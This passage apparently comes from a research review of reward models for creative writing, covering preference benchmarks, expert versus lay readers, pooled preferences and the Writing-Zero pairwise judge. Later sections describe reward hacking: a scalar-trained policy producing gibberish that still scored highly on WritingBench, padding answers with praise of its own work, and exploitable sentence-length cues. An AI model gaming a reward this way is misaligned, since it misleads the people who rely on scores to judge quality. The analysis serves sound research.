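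W²Bench scores reward models by rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Two recent scalar models from the Skywork series scored 0.754 and 0.825, or about 88% and 91% of pairs in the right order. Older Skywork models had scored between 46.8% and 53.1% on WritingPreferenceBench. This fits the idea that general-purpose reward models are much better at detecting a missing requirement than a dull style, although the two tests used different models and texts. W²Bench doesn't measure taste, since an answer can meet all five requirements and still be lifeless.

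WritingPreferenceBench does not fully separate taste from correctness. The annotators' criteria included grammar and whether a text met the prompt's constraints. The description of a score of 1 mentions awkward word choice and even writing in the wrong language, and the rejected Chinese texts have a median score of 1. The automatic filter should have removed the worst cases, but some of the remaining texts may still have been rejected for plain flaws.

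The pairs are also clearer than ordinary disagreements about writing. The two-of-three rule excludes little, because when three people each prefer one of two texts, at least two always agree. The one-point gap excludes much more. If some annotators love an ornate story and others prefer a spare one, their scores largely cancel out and the pair is dropped. In the English pairs that remain, the two texts differ by an average of 1.3 points on a three-point scale. Failing on pairs with such clear differences counts against the scalar models, at least as predictors of these annotators, but a high score would not show that a model can deal with contested cases. Ying and colleagues measured agreement among annotators during training but give no figure, so we don't know how high a model could realistically score.

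Ying and colleagues describe the texts in each pair as matched for length. Yet the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, with medians of 962 and 792. The lengths of the preferred texts also vary three times as much. Ying and colleagues take this variation as a sign that good writing comes in many lengths while mediocre writing follows a formula, but it could also mean that the length filter was loose. Since many reward models favour longer texts, the imbalance should have helped the scalar models, so it cannot explain why they did badly. It might have inflated the 81.8%, though. Comparing that figure with the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer text would show how much length contributed.

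The best evidence against the broad conclusion comes from *LitBench*, where length didn't help predict readers' choices and errors rarely separated winners from losers. A scalar model still learned to predict 78% of the choices because it had trained on tens of thousands of them. The scalar models in WritingPreferenceBench had no such training. AceMath-7B is a reward model for mathematics, and the others are for general use. Their low scores show that general training doesn't teach a model these annotators' taste, but not that a scalar model can't learn it.

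### Whether writing out reasoning helps

Ying and colleagues suggest that judging style may require a model to reason in words before it decides, because the RM-R1 models do this and scored highest. But these models also differ from the scalar ones in their training data and in the language models they started from. One RM-R1 model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 62.5% in English, no better than the scalar RM-Mistral-7B at 62.6%. Among the untrained judges, reasoning made no consistent difference. Two that reason first, Claude 4 Opus with extended thinking and o3, scored 61.0% and 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason first, was the most accurate at 68.7%.

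The *LitBench* experiment is better controlled because the team trained both kinds of generative model on the same pairs. The model trained to name the better story straight away reached 78% accuracy. The one trained to write an explanation first, imitating explanations by GPT-4.1, reached 72%, and larger versions of it reached up to 74%.

This does not prove that reasoning itself does harm, because a model trained on GPT-4.1's explanations may also have learned to judge as GPT-4.1 does, and GPT-4.1 matched Reddit readers' preferences on only 70.2% of pairs. The most direct test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B on their 263 pairs, and accuracy was 63.9% with reasoning and 61.6% without, a difference well within the margin of error. These results give little reason to think that explaining a verdict makes it more accurate, and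 they suggest that the judgments a model is trained on matter more.

### Human stories against machine stories

Forum members posted the stories in *LitBench*, and language models wrote those in WritingPreferenceBench, so neither dataset can show whether a reward model prefers machine-written prose to human prose. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,133 sets of four stories. The reward model has to pick the best story in each set, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

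In 509 sets, a human wrote one story and language models wrote the other three. The researchers presumed that the human story was the best, and annotators only had to confirm it. In the other 624 sets, language models wrote all four stories and four other language models scored them. When the scores largely agreed, annotators checked the models' ranking, which stood if an annotator could not decide. In the 230 sets where the models strongly disagreed, annotators ranked the stories themselves. Much of the standard in those 624 sets therefore came from language models.

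The eight existing scalar reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and four of them did worse than guessing. GPT-4o, with no special training, reached 66.3%. Xia and colleagues then trained their own scalar model on about 94,000 pairs of stories and reached 75.0%. The same training data gave only 61.4% when they started from a different language model.

Existing reward models did much worse on the sets with a human-written winner, which suggests that they favour machine-written stories. A widely used method that asks a language model to score stories showed the same pattern. It picked the official winner in 94% of the sets written entirely by machines but in only 54% of those with a human winner. The 94% partly reflects agreement between language models, since they had helped to choose those winners. The 54% is more worrying for training, because rewarding a policy with such a judge's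 scores would do little to make it write more like a person.

Xia and colleagues first trained a reward model to prefer original human story continuations over machine-written ones, but it scored below 30%. They think it learned surface differences between human and machine prose and ignored the quality of the story. They then had a language model write both continuations, let it draw on the human original for one of them, and treated that one as the better story.

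### Choosing among new stories

*LitBench* also used human readers to check its scalar reward model on newly generated stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst story for each prompt. 46 crowd-workers in the United States and Britain then compared the two, with 10 to 13 of them reading each pair.

The crowd-workers chose the reward model's favourite 56.4% of the time. The researchers present this as validation of their reward models, but the effect is small for a comparison between the highest- and lowest-scored of 64 stories. In the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a gap of 0.26 between the two scores. The stories may have been similar in quality, or the crowd-workers may not have shared the forum's taste. The reward model agreed with Reddit's readers 78% of the time on human stories, but the crowd-workers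 only slightly preferred its favourites among machine-written ones.

An appendix to *LitBench* supports this conclusion. The team tested its best reward model on five other sets of writing comparisons, mostly of machine-written texts and edited drafts. The model scored 66.8% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four. It seems to have learned what this forum's readers like in human-written stories, and this transferred poorly to other kinds of text.

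Xia and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked all 16. Several reward models then each picked one story per premise. Those trained on story pairs made the worse choice less than 30% of the time when compared directly with other reward models. But the more accurate of them chose stories with more very short and very long sentences than the official winners had, especially when it chose wrongly. The researchers suspect that it treats uneven sentence length as a sign of quality. A policy could exploit this by alternating short and long sentences without improving the story.

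Ren and colleagues also trained the same small model with each of three judges as the reward. The more accurately a judge had ranked answers on W²Bench, the higher the resulting model scored on a writing benchmark. The scores, from the most accurate judge to the least, were 64.4, 62.1 and 61.2, compared with 57.0 before training. However, a language model grades the texts in that benchmark, and three judges are too few to establish a rule. Jia and colleagues report a counterexample in *Writing-Zero*, where the less accurate of two judges produced the better writer.

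## Professional writers' edits and judgments

An editor's rewrite of a weak sentence shows exactly where the fault was, while a reader's choice between two drafts shows only which one they preferred, and both may be bad. For this reason, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on professional writers' corrections of machine-written prose. Its choices matched those of professional writers about two thirds of the time, but it predicted the votes of ordinary chatbot users no better than chance. Other experiments have found a similar difference between the preferences of trained and untrained readers.

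### How an edit becomes a preference pair

The corrections came from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers then edited. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words of fiction or non-fiction, with about eight edits in each. Suppose a model ends its story about the brother's van with "She realised that letting go was its own kind of love", and the editor cuts the line so that the story stops when the buyer drives off. The two versions form a preference pair, with the edited one labelled the winner on the assumption that the edit was an improvement. They differ only in the edits, so the fault is much easier to identify from this pair than from two unrelated drafts.

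LAMP also has a quality score from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the reward model to pick the better paragraph in each pair and to predict the scores of single paragraphs. They presented each pair in both orders so that position didn't indicate the answer. A thousand edited paragraphs produced 4,000 training examples, far fewer than the 43,827 pairs in *LitBench*.

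The most accurate version was a small model, ModernBERT-Large, which processes text but can't generate it. It turns each paragraph into a vector. One component calculates a score from that vector, and another compares the vectors of two paragraphs. The model averaged 74.3% on a benchmark that the team assembled from five existing sets of comparisons. The best version based on Llama 3.1, a far larger model, averaged 70.2% after the team trained it with written explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

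| Set of pairs | What the pairs contain | Edit-trained reward model | AI detector | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | A human text and a machine text | 99.8% | 100% | 7.5% | 67.7% |
| Art or Artifice | Long texts by people and models | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% | 85.4% |
| LAMP test set | Machine drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% | 41.4% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 67.5% |
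| LM Arena | Machine answers, with votes from the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% | 59.6% |

The reward model's average overstates how well it judges writing, because a model can do well on one of the test sets, Synthetic Mirror, just by telling human prose from machine prose. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, scored 100% on it. Without that set, the reward model's average falls to 67.9%. On pairs of human texts, it did no better than o3, which wasn't trained for the task. The reward model's clearest advantage was on machine drafts and their edited versions, the kind of text it was trained on.

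GPT-4o's 7.5% means that it chose the machine's text over the human one in more than nine pairs out of ten. This matters to anyone who uses a language model as a judge. In an example the researchers print, a language model compares a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022, with its own version and chooses its own, partly for "emotional depth".

### Choosing among twenty rewrites

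To test whether the scores were useful in practice, the team built an editing system that used them. GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. A copy of the same model, trained on the writers' edits, then marked and replaced weak phrases in each draft. It did this twenty times per draft. The reward model scored the rewrites, and the team discarded any that scored below the first draft.

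Nine professional writers from leading American creative-writing programmes ranked sets of three texts: the first draft, a surviving rewrite picked at random, and the rewrite with the highest score. Three writers ranked each set. The highest-scoring rewrite had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. Choosing the highest-scoring rewrite over a random one improved the average rank by 0.51, about three times the 0.17 gained by replacing the first draft with a random rewrite.

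The writers' preferences agreed with the reward model's scores 66% of the time, or 72.2% when the scores were more than a point apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it exceeded three points. The size of the gap therefore helps predict how often writers will agree with the model, which would be useful in GRPO, where the spacing between scores affects training.

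However, Chakrabarty and colleagues used the reward model only to select finished texts and didn't train a policy on its scores. On Gao and colleagues' scale, taking the best of 20 texts moves the output a distance of only about 1.4, so the test gave much less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes than reinforcement learning would. The losing text in every training pair is unedited machine prose, so a policy trained on the reward model's scores might raise them by dropping the verbal habits of 2024's chatbots and still write dull stories.

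The reward model also learned little from its training data about the difference between good and excellent human writing. The team tried to fix this by retraining it with 100 paragraphs by five prize-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that creative-writing students had published in literary magazines, all scored 7.5. The retrained model gave prize-winning authors a median of 8.9. It gave language models medians between 4.8 and 6.6 when their prompts were about 30 words long. When the prompts described the content in detail, the newest language models had medians around 7.0, and students who wrote from the same prompts had a median of 8.6. These results are hard to interpret because the team based the new training scores on the writers' standing instead of judging each paragraph.

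### Trained writers and ordinary readers

The reward model's 51% agreement with public votes could mean that people voted carelessly, or that the public and experts like different writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives better evidence, because expert and lay readers judged the same passages.

Researchers recruited 28 writers from leading Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. Each passage could be up to 450 words long and imitated one author. For each author, the writers received 20 excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen, taken from a real passage by that author. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same prompts. The researchers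 then paired 150 human passages with 150 machine passages.

Judges didn't know which passage was which. They chose the better written of the two and, in a separate task that also showed the original passage, the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers were the expert judges but never saw their own work. The ordinary readers were 516 college graduates in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

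For writing quality, experts chose the machine's passage over the human one about 27% of the time, and ordinary readers chose it about 57% of the time. These percentages come from odds ratios of 0.13 for experts and 1.82 for ordinary readers, where a ratio below 1 favours the human passages. The ratios are easy to misread because each divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Those odds are reciprocals, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the machine's passage. On style, experts again favoured the human passages, while ordinary readers showed no clear preference.

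Ordinary readers also disagreed with one another far more than the experts did. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For quality, it was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the ordinary readers. Two ordinary readers therefore agreed on roughly 55% of pairs, so one reader's choice is a very weak predictor of what another will like.

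The experts disliked the machine passages partly because they sounded machine-written. Pangram, an AI-text detector, recognised 97% of these passages, and the more confidently it flagged one, the less often the experts chose it. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. Ordinary readers were no less likely to choose the passages that Pangram flagged.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the judges' written reasons. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, and often said that a passage was "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning. The paper has 28 expert and 131 lay judges and seems to draw on the same experiment, so it helps explain the split but doesn't independently confirm it.

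### Training on an author's books

The experts' verdict changed when the researchers trained a model on the authors' books. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, meaning they continued its training on a small, specialised set of texts. Each copy learned to produce the excerpts from their descriptions. This method needs no preference pairs or reward model, since the author's words are the target.

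The fine-tuned models then wrote one passage per author, and the researchers paired each with the three MFA writers' passages for that author. The researchers had kept the author's original passage out of the training data.

| Share of judgments favouring the machine's passage | Expert readers | Ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
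| Style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

Pangram flagged only 3% of the new passages as AI-generated, and clichés no longer had a measurable effect on the experts' choices. Training on more of an author's books did not make the model noticeably better. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author.

This comparison has several limits. The human passages were imitations by MFA writers, so the result doesn't show that readers prefer the machine's imitation of Ishiguro to Ishiguro's own writing. The MFA writers had 20 excerpts to learn from, while the model had the complete works. Each fine-tuned model supplied only one passage, so the result rests on 30 pieces of machine writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the machine passages won more than half the quality judgments for 28 of the 30 authors, but that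 count combines expert and ordinary readers, and each passage had seven times as many ordinary judges as expert ones.

For a developer, the main gain is that there is no proxy reward to exploit. Stretching a story or ending it on a moral doesn't help the model unless the author did the same. It's also clear whose taste the model follows, but that person must be an existing author with enough published work to train on. This kind of training can't teach a model which of its own two drafts is better, and it provides no signal for improving on the author. The prompts in the experiment specified the events in detail, which left the model little to invent, so the experiment tested sentences and voice. Nobody in the experiment read anything longer than 450 words.

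Copying is another risk. The researchers checked that the passages did not repeat the books word for word, but *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* covers only one passage per author. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) presents evidence that fine-tuning can cause a model to reproduce verbatim text from copyrighted books it had already memorised. Chakrabarty and colleagues also argue that training on an author's collected works to imitate that author should not count as fair use under American copyright law.

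*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* also describes interviews with 21 of the writers after they learned that they had preferred machine-written passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing, and some began to question their own expertise. The paper reports expert preference for human writing as 82.7% before fine-tuning, and for machine writing as 62% afterwards. Both figures are slightly higher than those in the table, perhaps because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted the majority verdict on each pair.

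Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a March 2026 *New York Times* quiz as outside confirmation. More than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's. But an AI system chose the human passages before writing its own versions. The blogger mleddy (2026) complained about this in *AI or Humans?* and thought some of the human samples were not especially good.

Blind tests also don't measure how beliefs about authorship affect readers outside the laboratory. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, showed 556 people and 13 language models passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* alongside GPT-4's versions, sometimes with true labels and sometimes with swapped ones. Both people and models were biased towards passages labelled as human. A policy whose writing wins a blind comparison can therefore do worse with readers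 who know a model wrote it.

### Poems and five-sentence stories

Untrained readers had already preferred machine writing in an experiment on poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, used poems by ten famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers who were not poetry experts guessed whether each poem was by a human or a machine with 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 other people rated the poems on 14 qualities. According to a summary by Nature Asia, those who knew nothing about the poems' origin rated the machine's poems higher. Those who believed that a machine had written a poem rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, whether or not a machine had written it.

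Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were simpler and therefore easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Davis (2024) judged the machine's poems harshly in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) disagreed, arguing that people's poor taste does little to reduce the importance of the result.

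These positions are compatible because Davis is judging the poems, while the blog is about what readers choose. If these readers supplied the preference pairs, a reward model would learn to score the simple poems higher, and the policy would write more of the verse that Davis calls banal.

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas compared experts, non-experts and language models as judges of short stories. They asked 60 ordinary people and 60 language models for stories of at most five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoided the obvious plot. The three groups of judges rated the stories' creativity out of 5 and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one.

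| Judges | Human stories | Machine stories | Author guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| 96 non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The language models' ratings followed the same pattern as the non-experts' but were more extreme. Both the models and the non-experts gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words and lower ratings to stories that differed more from the others written for the same three words. The experts rated these unusual stories higher. The machine stories were longer and more alike, and the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared in them 33 times.

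Some other quality of the machine stories could have produced these correlations, because the analysis pooled human and machine stories, and the machine stories were both wordier and more similar. The correlations therefore don't establish that non-experts reward wordiness or dislike originality. The "experts" were also two psychology graduate students with some creative-writing experience, a weaker panel than the MFA writers.

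When the non-experts explained how they had spotted the machine stories, they called them wordy, convoluted and lacking in feeling, and described human stories as more enjoyable. Yet they had rated the machine stories as more creative. Perhaps they took elaborate language as a sign of creativity without enjoying it. Asking them which story was more creative might therefore produce a different reward model from asking which story they would rather read.

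### Pooling readers who disagree

Developers usually combine the choices of many labellers and fit one score per text. The passages by prompted models show how much that score depends on who the labellers are. Each pair had three judgments from experts and 19 from ordinary readers on quality and style. Pooling the quality judgments in those proportions gives the machine passages 53% of the choices, so a Bradley-Terry model would score them slightly higher than the human ones. If the two groups had the same preferences but supplied equal numbers of judgments, the machine passages would have received 42% of the choices and scored lower than the human ones.

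Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, where readers split 60 to 40 between plain and ornate prose, the fitted gap of 0.41 is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, which depends only on the share of readers who choose each draft.

Suppose the readers who prefer plain prose barely care, and would get 5.1 points of enjoyment from the plain draft and 5.0 from the ornate one. The readers who prefer ornate prose would get 9 points from the ornate draft and only 1 from the plain one. On average, readers would get 6.6 points from the ornate draft and about 3.5 from the plain one. But each reader still makes the same choice, so the reward gap stays at 0.41 in favour of plain prose, and a policy that developers optimise hard for this reward will still write almost entirely in plain prose.

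In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as a reader's taste. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

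They also prove that the standard method, a Bradley-Terry fit, ranks texts by their Borda count if it is given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. A text's Borda count, a term from voting theory, is the average probability that a reader prefers it to another text in the pool. This ranking always puts the majority's favourite first when there are only two texts, but may not when there are more.

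Adding a clumsy ornate draft to the pool changes which draft wins. The 60% of readers who favor plain prose rank the drafts plain, good ornate, clumsy ornate. The other 40% rank them good ornate, clumsy ornate, plain. The plain draft beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6. The good ornate draft beats the plain one only 40% of the time but always beats the clumsy one, so its average is 0.7 and it gets the highest score, even though most readers prefer the plain draft. The mixture of texts developers collect can therefore affect the winner as much as the readers do.

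Voters can also gain by lying under the Borda count. If the plain-prose readers pretended to prefer the clumsy ornate draft to the good one, the good draft's average would fall to 0.4 and the plain draft would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives labellers who know how developers use their choices a reason to misreport their preferences.

Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each text. In one version, it estimates an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every text, and calculates

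$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. A wide spread marks a text on which readers' standards conflict. The team tested this on chatbot replies that some labellers had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. For models trained on only one kind of label, the texts themselves accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in predicted scores. For a model trained on the mixture, the share fell to 53%, although nothing in the data said which standard a labeller had used.

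Developers can then reward a reply for the low end of its range, so that it has to satisfy both standards. The team tried this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. Scoring by the low end of the range, using another version of the method, cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

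The same caution could harm fiction. An ornate story that 40% of readers love and the rest dislike would have a wide range of scores and a poor low end. A policy trained on the low end would avoid such stories and write ones that nobody dislikes.

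## Writing-Zero, trained by a judge that compares two drafts

A reward model that predicts a range of scores still judges each text by itself. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, instead built a judge that compares two drafts for the same prompt. A draft earns its reward by beating another draft from the same policy. They called the resulting model Writing-Zero.

On creative writing, the judge that compares two drafts matched human preferences less often than a scalar reward model did. But the policy trained with the judge scored higher on the team's own test than the policy trained with the scalar model. The latter policy sometimes wrote gibberish but still got the top score on a public writing benchmark.

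### What the judge does with two drafts

The judge is a generative reward model that the team trained from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text. Its instructions set out a fixed procedure:

1. Decide what kind of request the prompt is, such as creative writing or a factual question.
2. Write criteria for this particular prompt, to add to four general ones.
3. Criticise both drafts under each criterion and give marks out of ten.
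4. Choose weights that add up to 100%, and calculate an average score for each draft.

The four general criteria are instruction following, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. None concerns prose, so any standard for style has to come from the criteria the judge writes itself.

The paper includes one complete judgment. The task is to write an essay based on a story about two ants that want the food behind a wall. One keeps climbing and falling off, while the other walks around the wall. The first draft argues that perseverance needs wisdom. The second is about enjoying the process more than the result, and never mentions the ants. The judge gave the first draft 9.54 and the second 4.5.

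The general criteria had 55% of the weight in that judgment, and language had 12%. The judge also scored the drafts for originality (8 and 6) but gave originality no weight, so those scores didn't affect the result. This pair was easy to judge because one draft had ignored the prompt. When both drafts stay on topic, the general criteria barely distinguish them, and the choice depends on whatever other criteria the judge included.

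### Training the judge and correcting for order

The judge's training data came from Alibaba's own set of about 200,000 preference pairs, of which 30,000 concerned writing. The team first trained a scalar reward model on the full set, then used it to select about 10,000 writing pairs in which the preferred text scored high and the other scored much lower. The judge therefore trained on far fewer pairs than the scalar model did, mostly ones where the scalar model's scores clearly favored one text.

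The preference data recorded only which text people had chosen, so the team needed examples of written criticism. To get them, it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 of the pairs, each in both orders. Claude scored the first text higher about 60% of the time, although the preferred text came first in half the cases. This is position bias, a tendency to favour a text because of where it appears. The GPT-5.2 judge in Chen and colleagues' test had the same bias.

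Jia and colleagues kept a pair only if Claude agreed with the human choice in both orders. Half of the pairs passed. After training on these examples, the new judge was also biased, but towards the second text.

The team then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, using the human choice as the right answer. The reward was 1 if the judge scored the preferred text at least two points higher and −1 if it scored that text lower. A smaller lead in the right order brought only part of the reward, so scores of 7.5 and 7.0 gave 0.25. This training moved the judge's average preference for the first text close to 50%, but the figure still fluctuated from batch to batch.

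To steady the judge, the team weighted its correct answers, and the swings became smaller. For example, if the judge picks the first text in 60 of 100 comparisons, its correct choices of the first text count 0.8 times as much (40 divided by 50), and its correct choices of the second count 1.2 times as much.

The team had to stop training the judge early. The training method skips a pair when the judge's attempts at it are all right or all wrong, since they then give no contrast to learn from. By the later stages, it was skipping more than 95% of pairs. Accuracy had not clearly levelled off, so a longer run might have produced a better judge.

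### Beating a randomly chosen draft

A judge that only compares can't tell GRPO how good a single rollout is. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm and called their version bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of drafts, say 16 stories about the van. The algorithm picks one at random as the reference, and the judge compares every draft with it. A draft's reward is

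$$R_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $S_i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ are the judge's scores for the draft and the reference. This reward is also the advantage, with no averaging or rescaling. A draft that wins by 9.54 to 4.5 gets the same +1 as one that wins by 7.1 to 7.0.

A draft's reward depends partly on which draft happens to be drawn as the reference. The tenth-best draft earns +1 if the reference is the eleventh-best and −1 if it is the ninth-best. This luck averages out over many draws. With a perfectly consistent judge, the best of 16 drafts beats 15 of the 16 possible references and earns 0.875 on average, while the worst always earns −1.

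A very good or very bad reference teaches the policy little, because nearly every draft gets the same reward. BRPO therefore drops the prompt when the rewards are too lopsided:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i R_i\right|}{16} > 0.6$$

If $k$ drafts beat the reference, the rewards add up to $k - (16 - k)$, or $2k - 16$. With 12 winners the sum is 8 and the ratio is 0.5, so the algorithm keeps the prompt. With 13 winners the sum is 10 and the ratio is 0.625, so it drops the prompt. The limit is symmetric, so the algorithm keeps a prompt only when from 4 to 12 drafts beat the reference.

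This filter wastes a lot of computation because it discards prompts only after the policy has written all 16 drafts and the judge has read them. If the judge ranks the drafts consistently and without ties, the number that beat a random reference is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15. Only nine of those 16 values are in the permitted range, so the algorithm discards about 44% of prompts.

A reference from the current group improves along with the policy. The team had considered using the best draft from an earlier round instead, but the policy soon surpassed that draft, and beating it then showed little.

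### A less accurate judge and a higher-scoring writer

The comparing judge agreed with people on 57.5% of 1,036 pairs of creative and cultural writing, while the scalar model agreed on 64.7%. On 831 pairs of everyday texts, such as messages to friends, the figures were 54.8% and 62.8%. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to the comparing judge's smaller training set. A majority vote over eight judgments raised the comparing judge's accuracy only to 59.2% on the creative and cultural pairs and 57.6% on the everyday ones.

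The team trained two policies with each reward. One started from Qwen3-32B-Base, without first being trained on examples of good answers, and the other from an Alibaba model that had already learned to reason and follow instructions.

| Starting model | Reward | WritingBench (out of 10) | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Scalar model, with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
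| Qwen3-32B-Base | Comparing judge, with BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Alibaba's instruction-trained model | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Alibaba's instruction-trained model | Scalar model, with GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Alibaba's instruction-trained model | Comparing judge, with BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The less accurate judge trained the better writer, perhaps because its mistakes were mostly random while the scalar model made more of the systematic errors that Gao and colleagues blamed for over-optimisation. At 57.5% accuracy, the better of two drafts earns an average reward of only 0.15 per comparison, but over thousands of rollouts that could be enough to slowly improve the policy.

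BRPO also limits how much a single strange draft can gain. Suppose one draft in 16 contains a trick that earns a very high score, and the scalar model scores the other 15 about equally. GRPO gives the odd draft an advantage of 3.87 and the others −0.26 each. Under BRPO, the odd draft's advantage is at most 1, and if that draft is the reference, nothing beats it and the algorithm drops the prompt. But this protection weakens as the trick spreads. Once half the drafts contain it, all of them will be rewarded whenever the reference is an ordinary draft.

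These explanations are guesses, because Jia and colleagues changed the type of reward model, its training data and the algorithm at once, and any of the three could account for the difference. A scalar model could also be used in BRPO, by checking whether each draft's score is higher than the reference's. Jia and colleagues don't report a run that does this, or one that uses the comparing judge in standard GRPO.

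The advantage of training with the comparing judge also depended on the starting model. On the in-house test, the policy trained with it scored 1.01 higher than the scalar-trained policy when both started from the base model, but only 0.24 higher when both started from the instruction-trained model. Most of the advantage appeared where the scalar-trained policy had broken down.

### High marks for gibberish

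The breakdown happened in the run that combined the base model with the scalar reward. Jia and colleagues report early cases in which the model's answers became largely unreadable, but they print no example and don't say how common these cases were. The model still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than every other model in their comparison, including DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55. They struck out the score in their table as possibly inflated.

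WritingBench contains 1,000 writing requests in six areas, only one of which is literature and art. According to *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes criteria for each request and another, trained as a critic, scores the responses. So a policy can do well by producing features that this critic overrates, even though it never trained on the critic's scores. The scalar reward model and the critic probably overrated some of the same features.

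Jia and colleagues struck out only that one score. The other scalar-trained policy also beat its counterpart on WritingBench, by 8.77 to 8.68, and they report no gibberish from it. So in both comparisons the scalar-trained policy scored higher on WritingBench, while the policy trained with the comparing judge did better on the in-house test. The gibberish is a good reason to distrust WritingBench in the first comparison, but a weaker one in the second.

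The scalar-trained policy also praised its own work. Its answers averaged 1,872 units in length, of which 417 explained how well the text met the request. Writing-Zero's answers averaged 1,292 units, with 58 spent on such explanation. The paper doesn't state the unit, which could be tokens or Chinese characters. Explanation took up 22% of the scalar-trained policy's answers and 4% of Writing-Zero's, and the extra explanation accounts for about three fifths of the difference in length.

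Examples from the other two policies show that the comparing judge did not eliminate the habit. One user asked for the text of a farewell card for a cat that had lived with them for 15 years. The scalar-trained policy wrote four cards and added notes on their design. Writing-R1 wrote one card, then a five-point list explaining, among other things, that the ending raises the cat's existence to a miracle. The difference was clearer when a user requested a message to a heartbroken friend. The scalar-trained policy added an analysis of its food metaphors, while Writing-R1 wrote only the message.

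### What people preferred

The in-house test consists of 211 user requests. Jia and colleagues scored the new models' answers with another reward model, Eval RM, which they had trained on people's preferences among earlier answers to the same requests.

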